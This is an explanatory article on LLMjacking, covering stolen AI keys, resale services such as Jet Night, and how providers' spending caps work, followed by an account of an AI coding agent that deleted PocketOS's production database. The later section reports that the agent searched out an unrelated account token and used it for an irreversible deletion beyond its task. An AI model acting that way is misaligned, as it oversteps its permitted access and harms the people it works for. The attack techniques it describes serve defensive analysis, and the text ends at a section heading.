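On November 2, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, published a report on LLMjacking. Mandiant had responded to several cases that year at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. The report's main figures, quoted in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026), are charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million at some organizations before the attackers lost access.

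Some thieves now specialize in breaking into companies, while others run what Google calls LLM Mixers, services that pool stolen access and resell it to subscribers. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, describes one called Jet Night, which sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google believes Jet Night can make a profit only by using stolen keys.

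The price alone is weak evidence, because a reseller can also cut costs by secretly substituting cheaper models, which Unit 42 warns buyers about. But Google found an attacker supplying Jet Night with stolen keys. The service has announced several outages on its Telegram channel, which probably happened because victims discovered the thefts and revoked their keys.

That attacker made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, at least 17 a second, and left the victim with almost $1 million in charges. If those calls account for the whole bill, they cost a little under $2 each on average. That would be expensive for a chat message but is plausible for a coding agent that sends long files with each request. The bill may also include other calls, since a day that cost almost $1 million would probably not be described as "more than $100,000 in a single day".

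Jet Night would need about 16,000 subscribers to take in as much in a month. It can sell access for a small fraction of what the victim pays and still make money, because it pays almost nothing for that access.

Google's figures come from large cases it chose to report, so they are not averages. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) notes that Google gives no totals for incidents, victims or losses. Unit 42 also describes thefts that led to nearly $1 million in charges before discovery. Some of these thefts may be among Google's cases, since a victim can hire more than one security company.

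Many buyers are developers looking for cheap access. Sysdig found in 2024 that others had been banned by AI companies or lived in countries under sanctions. More recently, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that the security company Bitsight had found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums. Techzine, citing Google's research, reported that the average market price of an AI account doubled in 2026. Demand therefore seems to be growing, though the accounts may also have become more useful, which would raise the price even without more buyers.

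### Victims that had never used AI

Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that in several of Mandiant's incidents, the victim had never activated the AI services it was billed for. The security engineer Marc David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, adds that the attackers used stolen keys to switch on services such as Bedrock or the Gemini API. A company can therefore get a large bill for AI it never decided to use.

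A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 broke in through a misconfigured service account key and gave itself access to an AI service. Once it had keys for the service, it tried to create more and to enable related services in the victims' cloud projects. The charges soon passed $100,000, TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports. Another attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts to get around rate limits and checked the provider's billing page to see how much the victim owed.

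These credentials could call models and also change what the account offered and who could use it. Whether their authority had grown depends on when they were created. Suppose a company created an administrator's key in 2019, before its cloud provider sold language models. A thief could already have used it to rent machines and mine cryptocurrency, which Google describes as a gradual drain compared with LLMjacking. Once the provider added models, the same key could cost its owner $100,000 in a day. That would be silent privilege expansion through a broad grant. If the company had instead created the key in 2025, when the provider already sold models, the key would have been too powerful from the start.

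Attackers also try not to trigger alarms before they are ready. One group collected API keys from public GitHub pages and tested each by requesting a single token of output. Such a request costs almost nothing, and the victim's security tools did not detect it. A company that watches only for high spending would learn of the theft when the resale began. If it also looked for tiny test requests, it might have time to cancel the key before then.

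### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated exposed AI systems, and recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) named the campaign and traced part of the traffic to a marketplace called silver.inc.

The operation had three stages. First, bots searched the internet for AI systems that anyone could reach. Computers linked to silver.inc then tested these systems by listing the available models and checking the quality of their answers, usually two to eight hours after public scanning activity. Finally, silver.inc sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the retail price, and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal.

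The honeypot attracted several groups, so the 35,000 sessions do not measure the size of this operation. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for MCP servers, which can give access to a company's files and databases. A honeypot also has no real customers or bills, so it shows what attackers try and how quickly they arrive, but not what they cost their victims.

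Most of the targets were systems with no password, such as servers running Ollama, a program for using language models on one's own machine. The owner of such a server loses computing capacity but does not pay a provider for each token. *LLMjacking*, a history published by Sysdig (Morin, 2026), counts the use of both exposed systems and stolen credentials as LLMjacking. Much of Operation Bizarre Bazaar would not qualify under a narrower definition that requires someone else's credentials. Still, the operation shows that resellers had an organized way to test and sell access months before Google's report.

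### Measured bills and estimated maximums

Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024, and the press published large cost figures almost immediately. GBHackers (2024) estimated how much it could cost a victim per day if a thief used their models as much as possible. Four months later, CyberInsider reported a higher estimate for Claude 3 Opus, then one of the most expensive models.

Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* reports measured usage from early 2025 for a resale proxy, a server that passes customers' requests to models using other people's keys. A captured usage page showed that the proxy had processed 2.2 billion tokens in about four and a half days.

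| Figure | Date | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| More than $46,000 a day | May 2024 | Estimate for maximum use |
| More than $100,000 a day | September 2024 | Estimate for maximum use of an expensive model |
| $21,868 in about 4.6 days | Early 2025 | Measured use at one resale proxy |
| About $600,000 in three weeks | March 2026 | Value of the free credits used at METR |
| More than $100,000 in one day | 2026 | Charges in Mandiant's cases |
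| Almost $1 million | 2026 | Charges to the victim whose key supplied Jet Night |

The proxy's usage is about $4,800 a day across at least 36 keys, or roughly $130 per key. That is far below the 2024 estimates, and an owner with a large cloud bill might not notice it. But by 2026, the worst real bills had reached what had been a theoretical maximum two years earlier. Request volume had grown too. CyberInsider reported a one-day spike of 85,000 Bedrock requests in July 2024, while the attacker supplying Jet Night made almost six times as many in a third of a day.

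Even a measured charge may differ from what the victim pays, but Unit 42 says victims have very little recourse to recover the money and the cost can bankrupt a smaller business. An attacker who takes over a developer's account, rather than just a key, may also be able to remove its billing limits and turn off its usage alerts.

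## Spending caps and how much they stop

A hard spending cap of a few thousand dollars would probably have ended the theft at METR on its first day. Caps work less well against the fastest thefts, because providers add up costs more slowly than a thief can run them up. Some caps also rise automatically.

### Four kinds of limit

Suppose the bicycle shop usually spends $20 a month on its language model and never wants to pay more than $50. It could use any of four controls:

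- A budget alert only emails the owner when costs pass $50.
- A rate limit restricts how many requests or tokens the shop can use per minute. It slows a thief without ever stopping one. At just 10 cents a minute, the shop would owe $4,320 after 30 days.
- With a prepaid balance, the shop buys $50 of credit, and requests fail when the credit runs out.
- With a hard spending cap of $50, the shop pays afterwards instead.

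Threshold billing doesn't cap spending, though it is easy to mistake for a cap. The provider charges the customer's card each time the balance reaches a set amount, but doesn't stop the service. In *Google Cloud Is Moving Accounts To Threshold Billing*, Lane (2026) describes receiving an email in November about the move.

An alert also depends on up-to-date billing data. TechRadar reports that the solo developer who received the $15,400 Gemini bill revoked the key within minutes of an alert, but Google's billing system was so far behind that the thief had already run up the whole amount.

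### Google's caps for Gemini

Until March 2026, developers could not set a hard limit on what they spent on Gemini. In August 2025, a pricing error led Google to charge some of them for images they had never generated, and one reported a bill of more than $70,000, according to PPC Land (2026). Google's dashboards took up to 48 hours to show accurate usage, so customers could not tell right away what was happening.

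On March 16, 2026, Google introduced optional monthly spending caps for individual projects. Stephen and Babar (2026) warn in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* that these caps take about ten minutes to act and that customers must pay for anything used in the meantime.

In April, Google added a compulsory cap for each billing account, which can pay for many projects. The amount depends on the account's usage tier. Google's *Billing* gives these figures:

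| Tier | How an account qualifies | Monthly Gemini cap |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Links an active billing account | $250 |
| Tier 2 | Has paid $100, and 3 days have passed since its first payment | $2,000 |
| Tier 3 | Has paid $1,000, and 30 days have passed since its first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |

When an account reaches its cap, Google pauses Gemini in all of the account's projects until the first of the next month. According to the April version of Google's *Billing*, customers could not change these caps, but by October they could ask for an increase. Neither kind of cap is available to customers who pay by invoice, who are often large companies.

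API keys have no billing settings of their own. If the shop's website and its product-description tool use separate keys in the same project, they share one cap. To give one key a smaller cap, the shop has to put it in a separate project.

### A ceiling that rises with past payments

Google automatically moves an account to the next tier as soon as it qualifies. Stephen and Babar present this as a benefit because growing customers get more capacity with less friction. But payments for every Google Cloud product count towards the tier, not only those for Gemini. A company that pays $50 a month for Maps reaches $1,000 after 20 months. It can then qualify for a Gemini cap of at least $20,000 without having used Gemini.

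Those earlier payments show that the customer pays its bills. They don't show that it wants to be able to spend $20,000 on AI.

A thief's spending might also raise the cap. Suppose a Tier 1 account is several months old, has paid Google $60 in total and is billed after use. A thief spends $250, and Google charges the card. The account has paid $310, which is enough for Tier 2. If the thief then spends up to the new cap of $2,000 and that charge also goes through, the account qualifies for Tier 3. Google says upgrades usually take effect within ten minutes. These upgrades follow from the published rules, but Google may have checks that prevent them.

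The closest thing to a documented case appears in *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026). One customer believed a cap would stop any bill above $250. Google says it can raise such a cap to $100,000 without the customer's involvement once the account is more than a month old and has spent $1,000 over its lifetime.

Johnson also interviewed Rod Danan, who runs a company that helps people prepare for job interviews. Danan had published a Maps key on his site, as Google advised, and for years his bill never exceeded $50 a month. In March 2026, Google charged his card $10,138 within minutes, almost entirely for generating videos and images with its models. Danan said he had spending caps. An automatic upgrade may not have caused the charge, because Google began enforcing the tier caps only in April.

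The compulsory caps were still an improvement, since accounts previously had no Gemini limit. But a customer might see $250 on the billing page, rely on it and not learn that the figure has changed. The customer can avoid this by setting a project cap, which stays the same when the account changes tier.

### How far a bill can overshoot

A provider's servers handle requests from many customers at once. To enforce a cap, the provider has to collect usage records from those servers, convert them into dollars, add them up and make the servers refuse further requests. The servers keep accepting requests until this process finishes. The cost of a request is also uncertain at the start, because nobody knows how long the model's answer will be.

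The most a thief can cost the owner is roughly

L = C + r × d + q

where C is the cap, r is the thief's spending per minute, d is the delay in minutes, and q is the cost of work the provider has already accepted and will finish.

The attacker who supplied Jet Night ran up almost $1 million in eight hours, or about $2,080 a minute. At that rate, a thief would reach a $250 cap in about seven seconds. If charges continued for ten minutes after that, the owner would owe more than $21,000. Lowering the cap to $50 would save only $200.

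Most thefts are slower:

| Theft | Average cost per minute | Ten-minute delay | One-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, $600,000 in three weeks | $20 | $200 | $29,000 |
| Gemini bill of $82,000 in 48 hours | $28 | $280 | $41,000 |
| Jet Night's supplier, almost $1 million in eight hours | $2,080 | $21,000 | The whole bill |

A cap that acts within ten minutes would have prevented nearly all the loss in each case, based on average spending rates, though a thief may spend much faster at times. Such a cap can still stop the spending sooner than deleting the key, since Leon found that deleted Google keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes.

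The formula's last term, q, matters more as customers give models longer tasks. Google now warns that batch jobs and agent sessions can continue past a project's cap. In April, its warning mentioned only batch jobs. A thief who submits a large batch just before the cap takes effect may get all of it processed.

### Using a rate limit to shrink the overshoot

A rate limit reduces r, and therefore the overshoot, but only if it counts the right thing. Jet Night's supplier made about 1,040 requests a minute. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a customer in the lowest standard tier can make 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Opus 5.5, so that limit would not have slowed the attacker.

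Token limits are stricter. The same customer can send Opus 5.5 at most 2 million input tokens and receive at most 400,000 output tokens a minute. If a model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, each limit allows $10 of use a minute, or $20 together. The overshoot after ten minutes is then $200 instead of $21,000, or $1,000 in the highest standard tier, where the limits are five times as high.

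The real maximum is higher. Many models have separate limits, so a thief who uses five of them at once can spend several times as much. Anthropic also doesn't count text that the model reads from a cache toward these limits, although the customer still pays a reduced price for it.

Anthropic also has a ramp limit, which restricts how quickly usage can grow. Each minute, a customer can exceed its recent peak only by a fixed amount. That amount varies, but suppose it is 50,000 tokens and a quiet account starts at that level. A thief could use 50,000 tokens in the first minute, 100,000 in the second and 500,000 in the tenth, for a total of 2.75 million over ten minutes. With only a limit of 2 million a minute, the thief could have used 20 million. An owner with steady traffic would rarely notice a ramp limit, but one who suddenly starts a large job would. Batch jobs are exempt.

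Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them. A provider that can do this could also multiply the count by the price and enforce at least an approximate dollar cap almost as fast. The ten-minute delay therefore seems to result from how Google built its billing system, and Google could probably shorten it.

When Google automatically upgrades an account to a higher tier, both its spending cap and its rate limits rise, so someone with a stolen key can spend more in total and spend it faster.

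### Prepaid credit and automatic refills

Since March 23, 2026, Google has required many new Gemini customers to pay at least $5 in advance. When the balance reaches zero, every key in every project on the customer's billing account stops working for Gemini.

Prepayment has the same delay as a cap, so the balance can go negative. Google deducts the shortfall from the customer's next purchase of credit, so a customer who never buys more might never pay it. Google expects customers with a project cap to pay for any overshoot.

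Google recommends auto-reload, which buys more credit whenever the balance runs low. In Google's example, the system adds $100 when less than $30 remains. This prevents interruptions but lets a thief keep spending until the card or the bank refuses the charge. By October, Google had added an optional monthly limit on these automatic purchases. With a limit of $300, the shop could lose its remaining balance, another $300 and whatever the thief used during the delay.

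### Caps for the rest of Google Cloud

On July 28, 2026, Google offered spending caps in its main billing console as a public preview. Nambi (2026) says in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* that the caps act "within minutes" for AI services. Google released them fully in November.

Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four services that can have a cap: the Gemini API, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), and two services that run customers' own code, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. Aleinikov (2026), in *Google Cloud Budget Spend Caps*, counts six by including two Firebase products, which Firebase says use services already among the four.

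Aleinikov notes that the caps do not stop spending on rented machines, BigQuery or data leaving Google's network. An AI agent that keeps running expensive BigQuery queries can therefore cost any amount, even if spending on its language model is strictly capped. The caps do not cover Google Maps either, so a stranger who copies a public Maps key can still run up Maps charges.

Each cap covers one service in one project. A company with 40 projects that wants to limit both Gemini and the Agent Platform needs 80 caps, and a project it creates next month starts without any. Customers can create caps with a program, but somebody has to remember to run it for new projects. Google deletes these caps if someone moves the project to another billing account. Caps set in AI Studio survive the move, but the month's spending count resets to zero.

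Google estimates costs at list prices, ignoring discounts, so that it can act quickly. A company with a 20% discount and a $1,000 cap would lose service after spending about $800. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for speed, and the company can set a higher cap to compensate.

The riskiest feature is the button for lifting a cap. Suppose a thief uses up the shop's cap on the 10th, and an employee assumes the new product pages are popular and clicks the button to restore service. The cap will not trigger again that month unless someone raises its amount, so the thief can spend without a limit for about 20 days. Nambi advertises the single click as an advantage. It would be safer if Google asked for a new amount before restoring service.

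### What other providers do by default

OpenAI separates alerts from hard limits. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a customer's monthly limit stops requests only if the customer also turns on "Enforce a hard limit". OpenAI also sets its own usage limit for each organization and, according to *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits*, automatically moves customers to higher tiers as they spend more.

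Anthropic's three standard tiers have monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000, so an account promoted from the second tier to the third can spend 200 times as much. Large customers on its Custom tier have no monthly cap.

EconoTimes' *AWS Expands Bedrock With Access Controls* (2026) reports that AWS introduced Bedrock Gateway on December 1, 2026, to manage model access and spending. Companies can set a dollar budget for each user and group, and the gateway checks that budget before a request reaches the model, according to PR Newswire's *Amazon Bedrock新增成本控制与智能路由功能，让企业更有信心在生产环境中规模化部署AI*. This should allow less overspending than adding up costs afterward. A thief whose stolen credential can call Bedrock directly might bypass the gateway, unless the company blocks such calls.

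Before then, customers had to build their own limits for individual users. *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* describes one design that reads billing records, costs about $3.50 a month and reacts after roughly an hour. Another reads the log of model requests, costs about $15.50 a month and reacts almost immediately.

| Provider | Hard cap for paid AI use? | On by default? | Applies to | Who pays the overshoot? |
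|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini API | Yes, except for customers who pay by invoice | Account cap: yes. Project cap: no | Billing account or project | Customer |
| OpenAI | Yes | OpenAI's own limit: yes. Customer's hard limit: no | Organization or project | Probably the customer |
| Anthropic | Yes, except on the Custom tier | Tier cap: yes. Customer's lower limit: no | Organization or workspace | Unclear |
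| Amazon Bedrock | Yes, through Bedrock Gateway | No | User or group | Unclear |
| Microsoft Azure, as of 2025 | Only for accounts using included credit | Yes, for those accounts | Subscription | Unclear |

None of these caps applies to a single API key by default. Users can cap one key by giving it its own Anthropic workspace or Google project, but this takes more work. A limit on Anthropic's default workspace may not count agent sessions, though the organization's limit does.

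Providers can also weaken a cap. In 2024, OpenAI's project limits rejected any request above the cap, and Willison (2024) was pleased that he could finally publish an AI demo without risking bankruptcy if it became popular. Later, a user reported in the OpenAI forum thread *Project limits not being respected* that support had confirmed the limits now only sent notifications, though the documentation still called them hard limits. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, another user reported spending $1,800 on a project with a $1,000 cap.

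These reports come from users, who disagree about when the hard limits stopped working. If the first report is right, OpenAI turned customers' caps into alerts without clearly telling them. A stolen key would then have become much more dangerous, even though its permissions and the amount on the settings page hadn't changed. OpenAI's current documentation describes hard limits again, so customers who set an amount years ago should check that enforcement is on.

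### When a cap causes the damage

OpenAI warns that a hard limit can interrupt a customer's live product. A day without AI product descriptions is a nuisance for a shop, but a month-long pause could cost a company that sells an AI service more than the stolen tokens.

Account-wide caps make this worse, because a thief who steals a key from a test project can use up the whole account's allowance, and Google then pauses the company's live app too. At the rate of Jet Night's supplier, a $2,000 cap would last about a minute. Someone who only wanted to hurt the company could use up the cap to take its AI features offline until the first of the next month. Separate project caps reduce this risk, because the test project reaches its own limit first.

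Caps can also stop service by mistake. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED "monthly spending cap exceeded" despite cap set to ¥20,000*, a developer reports that Gemini refused requests for more than 15 hours, although the project had spent only ¥9,089. The developer had set the cap over an hour earlier, so Google's system may still have been using an older amount. A billing error like the one in August 2025 could also record spending that never happened and trigger caps everywhere at once. Even then, customers might prefer an interruption to a false bill of $70,000.

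Some customers want no limit. Donald, in *Why "[Billing Update] Gemini API usage tier updates and billing caps*, asks why Google can't "just charge us and let us pay". That is a fair request from a company with a large budget and good monitoring. It is a reason to let customers remove a cap, but it is little help in choosing the default for customers who have never considered the question.

### Asking for an amount before the first use

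A provider could keep paid AI use off until the owner sets a monthly spending limit. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, because an owner who set the limit too low would soon notice failed requests.

If Google had asked the developer in Leon's example how much her prototype should be able to spend, she might have answered $100. A stranger with the company's old Maps key could still have used Gemini, but the loss would probably have been hundreds of dollars rather than tens of thousands. The limit would not have protected the company's files, since listing and reading them costs very little.

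The strongest objection is that thieves with powerful credentials could enter a cap amount themselves. Some of Mandiant's victims had never used AI until an attacker switched it on, so requiring an amount would have helped them only if the stolen credential lacked permission to set it. Google's main billing console has a separate permission for setting caps, but AI Studio also lets anyone with the broad Editor role on a project set them.

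Google is moving towards this arrangement by switching existing Gemini customers from paying after use to prepaid credit, while their other Google Cloud services are still billed after use. Once Google switches an account that has only used Maps, Gemini should not run on it until somebody buys credit. Somebody would then again have to decide to spend money before the first paid request, provided the account has no automatic refill and does not pay by invoice.

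### Who pays a disputed bill

Google's rules put most of the risk on the customer. Customers pay for any usage that continues after a cap should have stopped it, and Google normally doesn't refund prepaid credit. When customers reported thefts to Johnson, Google said most such cases come from leaked credentials and advised people to protect their keys. It told Danan that it had found no evidence of fraud, and it refused a refund.

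After Johnson's article appeared, Google reimbursed both customers named in it, but said it would keep raising spending caps automatically. The timing suggests that publicity helped. A customer with the same claim but no press coverage may have a harder time getting reimbursed.

In 2023, Google offered compensation of up to $1 million to customers if attackers used their accounts to mine cryptocurrency, provided the customers had enrolled in the premium tier of its security service (Weiss, 2023, *Google Cloud says it will reimburse customers up to $1 million*). A similar promise for stolen AI use would give Google a strong reason to shorten the delay in its caps, because Google would pay for any spending above the cap.

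Credit card fraud protections may help less than customers expect. US law limits a person's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50, but a thief with a stolen API key never uses the card. Google charges it under an agreement with the cardholder, so the bank may treat the charge as a billing dispute rather than card fraud.

Disputing a charge can also disrupt a developer's payments for other services. After the August 2025 billing error, one developer went through the bank to dispute charges that Google's own support staff had called mistakes. Google then disabled the developer's payment profile for all its services, including the Play Store and YouTube Premium, according to PPC Land. To restore the profile, Google asked for pictures of an identity document and the payment card, but the bank had already told the developer to destroy the card.

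## A hosting token that let an AI agent delete a database

Deleting a database costs almost nothing, so a spending cap cannot prevent it. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental businesses with software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent used an access token that nobody had given it. Nobody has reported that a thief or a planted instruction was involved.

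### Nine seconds on a Friday

PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a company that runs other companies' software on its servers. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, it was doing routine work in staging, a copy of the system used to test changes before customers see them.

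The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a customer's data. It needed a Railway token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single request to Railway's API, which deleted the volume and the production database on it, the live one that customers used. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

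The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild the bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and emails. Some new customers were missing from the database, although the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not say whether it could recover the data. On April 27, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that it took less than an hour once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepped in. Earlier reports based on Crane's post, such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, describe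 a loss that turned out to be temporary.

### What each side confirmed

Railway published its own account, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It agrees with Crane's on the main events, but some well-known details come only from Crane or from the agent:

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The agent found a token and used it to delete a production volume | Crane and Railway |
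| The API deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation | Crane and Railway |
| The token had far more access than its job required | Crane and Railway |
| PocketOS created the token only to manage domains | Crane |
| The deletion took nine seconds | Crane |
| The backups were gone | Crane; Railway says they only looked unavailable |
| The agent expected to delete only staging data | The agent's explanation |

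The disagreement about backups matters to other Railway customers. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so Crane concluded that PocketOS's backups were gone. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. In an email to Live Science for *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the company mentioned both kinds without saying which it had used to recover PocketOS's data. If the data came from the disaster backups, Crane was right that the ordinary ones gave no protection. In August, Railway still told customers that volume backups do not protect against deleting the volume.

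The agent's explanation received the most attention. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken every principle it was given. Live Science notes that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation, and may write what the user seems to want. Such an explanation can fairly summarize which checks are missing from the agent's log, such as reading Railway's documentation, but it is poor evidence of why the agent skipped them.

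The explanation may also be too harsh. The safety rule it quotes forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and the request to Railway was not a git command, so deleting the database clearly went against the rule's purpose but did not break its wording. Crane says that both Cursor's built-in rules and PocketOS's own rules failed, which is true in the sense that neither stopped the deletion.

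### Why a domain token could delete a disk

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services, with Railway's command-line tool. Railway offers three kinds of token in its dashboard, plus OAuth for apps that act on a user's behalf. Railway's *Public API* describes how far each one reaches:

| Credential | Where it works | What it can do there |
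|---|---|---|
| Account token | All the user's workspaces | Anything the user may do |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Reach all of its resources |
| Project token | One environment in a project, such as staging | No stated limit on types of action |
| OAuth token | Workspaces or projects the user selects | What the user approves |

PocketOS's token was an account token, the broadest kind. Railway's three types of dashboard token differ in where they work, but none has a setting that limits it to domains or prevents deletions, so Crane's intended use for the token did not restrict what it could do.

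OAuth tokens do have limits. In *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, brezzy1337, a Railway customer, asked why a token could create services but not delete them. A Railway employee answered that it must be an OAuth token without an administrator scope, because personal API tokens "bypass that check entirely". So an app connected through OAuth might have been unable to delete a service that a personal API token stored in a text file could delete with no further check.

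Crane's main complaint is that nothing warned PocketOS how much the token could do, and that the company would never have stored it if it had known. Railway largely accepts this. Abdelwahab writes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave the token more access than the work needed.

Crane goes too far in calling every Railway token "effectively root" (able to do anything) and in saying that customers cannot limit tokens by environment, since project tokens are limited that way. But Crane is right that customers could not limit tokens by type of action, which weakens Abdelwahab's reply that the right scope existed. PocketOS's domains presumably pointed to its live services, so a project token for managing them would have had to work in production. Railway's description does not suggest that such a token would have been prevented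 from deleting a production volume. It would have protected PocketOS's other projects, but perhaps not this database.

Customers had asked for narrower tokens before. In a forum thread from around 2024, a user named pascal wanted a scoped token but could not get a project token to work, and a reply suggested using an account token instead. That advice solves the immediate problem, but it can also leave tokens with full access in files where people expect limited ones.

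### A 48-hour undo

The API's second weakness was that it deleted volumes immediately, whereas Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to change their minds.

Railway knew before the PocketOS incident that deleting a volume through the API differed from deleting it in the dashboard. On April 13, eleven days before the incident, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same API request. Two volumes were attached at the same place, the database would not start, and antjanlaban removed the one that contained the data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

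That customer does not mention an AI agent, so the missing delay was a danger to people as well and would have been worth fixing even without the PocketOS incident. Railway fixed it only after Crane's post had spread widely, much as Google reimbursed its customers after press coverage. Other customers also can't count on getting their data back as PocketOS did. In *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, shkumbin was told that Railway does not recover data lost through a user's own actions.

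Since the repair, volume deletions through the API can also be undone for 48 hours, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288*. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting the backups too. A reply in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, confirms the 48-hour grace period.

Crane had instead asked for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of Crane's examples, typing the volume's name, would not have worked, because an agent can type the name too. A text message to the owner would be harder to get around, but it would interrupt every script that deletes volumes automatically. An undo lets those scripts run as before, so it is the better choice for an API that programs have relied on for years.

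The new delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so an undo would probably have solved the problem that afternoon. But if an agent deleted a rarely used volume at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the deletion would become final at 4 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone came back to work. The delay also applies only to deletions. A program with an account token can still use the same API to change a project's settings or reset a database password.

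### What changed in the tokens

Railway promised to make the reach of each token clearer, and its documentation now has a table of token types and a warning not to share account tokens. The types themselves seem unchanged. In August 2026, dimau, in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, asked for a read-only token so that an agent could not delete production data. The accepted answer was that Railway had none. It recommended Railway's MCP server and written instructions telling the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, although PocketOS had also written safety rules for its agent.

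Railway has since added access groups, which let large customers choose which projects each employee can reach. Railway's *Access groups* warns that the groups do not restrict workspace tokens, because those tokens do not belong to any person. After an administrator turns the groups on, a project may disappear from an employee's dashboard while a token on that employee's laptop can still open it. Railway advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access.

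The MCP server is the larger improvement, and it predates the incident. Railway's *Changelog #0286* (2026) announced it on April 17, when it had only seven tools. The user signs in through a browser and picks the projects that the agent may reach, so the agent does not need a stored token. Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after an hour, although an app can get permission to renew them.

Crane accused Railway of building this server on the same authorization model that had just failed. That is unfair, since the server lets users choose projects, unlike the account token. But Abdelwahab overstates the server's safety by writing that its predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The tools limit only what an agent does through the server. If an old account token is still on the same computer, an agent can find it and call the API directly, as Cursor did.

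### Too broad from the start

PocketOS's token had account-wide access from the time PocketOS created it, and Railway's API had always carried out any authenticated request, so the token gained no new power in April. By the definitions used for the Google keys, this was a misconfiguration that Railway's design encouraged, not silent privilege expansion.

Before PocketOS used agents, the token was dangerous mainly if a thief got into the computer or a developer made a mistake with it. The agent added a new risk because it could search files, recognize a credential and use it, and it kept going until it found one that worked. A developer with a credential problem in staging would probably have looked for the correct staging credential or asked a colleague. An ordinary script would have stopped with an error message, because nobody had programmed it to look elsewhere.

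This changes how to work out what an agent can do. Suppose it can read n credentials, with effective authorities A₁ to Aₙ. Its reach is then

A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ

that is, everything that any of them allows, whichever one the owner meant it to use. If PocketOS had given the agent a perfectly narrow staging credential, the account token in the other file would still have put the whole account within reach. Reading a file therefore becomes a much more important permission than it looks.

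Hardy's compiler, the original confused deputy, also had authority from two sources. Tymshare's staff had deliberately given it the second one, whereas nobody at PocketOS decided that the agent should manage Railway volumes.

A commenter in sungkhum's thread said customers would be fine as long as they did not leave a production key in a random file. This is good advice, but it works only for owners who know what their credentials can do. PocketOS did not know it had left such a key in a file, because Crane thought the file contained a token for domains, which few people would guard as carefully as their database password.

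*Agent Authenticator* (2026), a paper proposing a new way for agents to prove their identity, sorts failures of this kind into four classes, and the PocketOS incident fits all of them. The agent could read the token, which worked from anywhere. The safety rules were text that the agent itself was supposed to follow. The token allowed far more than its job needed. And Railway's API could not distinguish the agent from a person or a deployment script, so it handled its request the same way. Some services have started to distinguish agents from other callers. Snowflake's *Sep 3, 2026* (2026), for example, describes a limit on permissions that applies only while an agent is acting for a user.

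Credentials of this kind are common. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 88% need credentials. About 53% rely on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth. The paper also cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages, 2,117 of them still valid. An agent could therefore find many credentials, but these figures don't measure how often agents look for them.

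### How often agents use credentials nobody gave them

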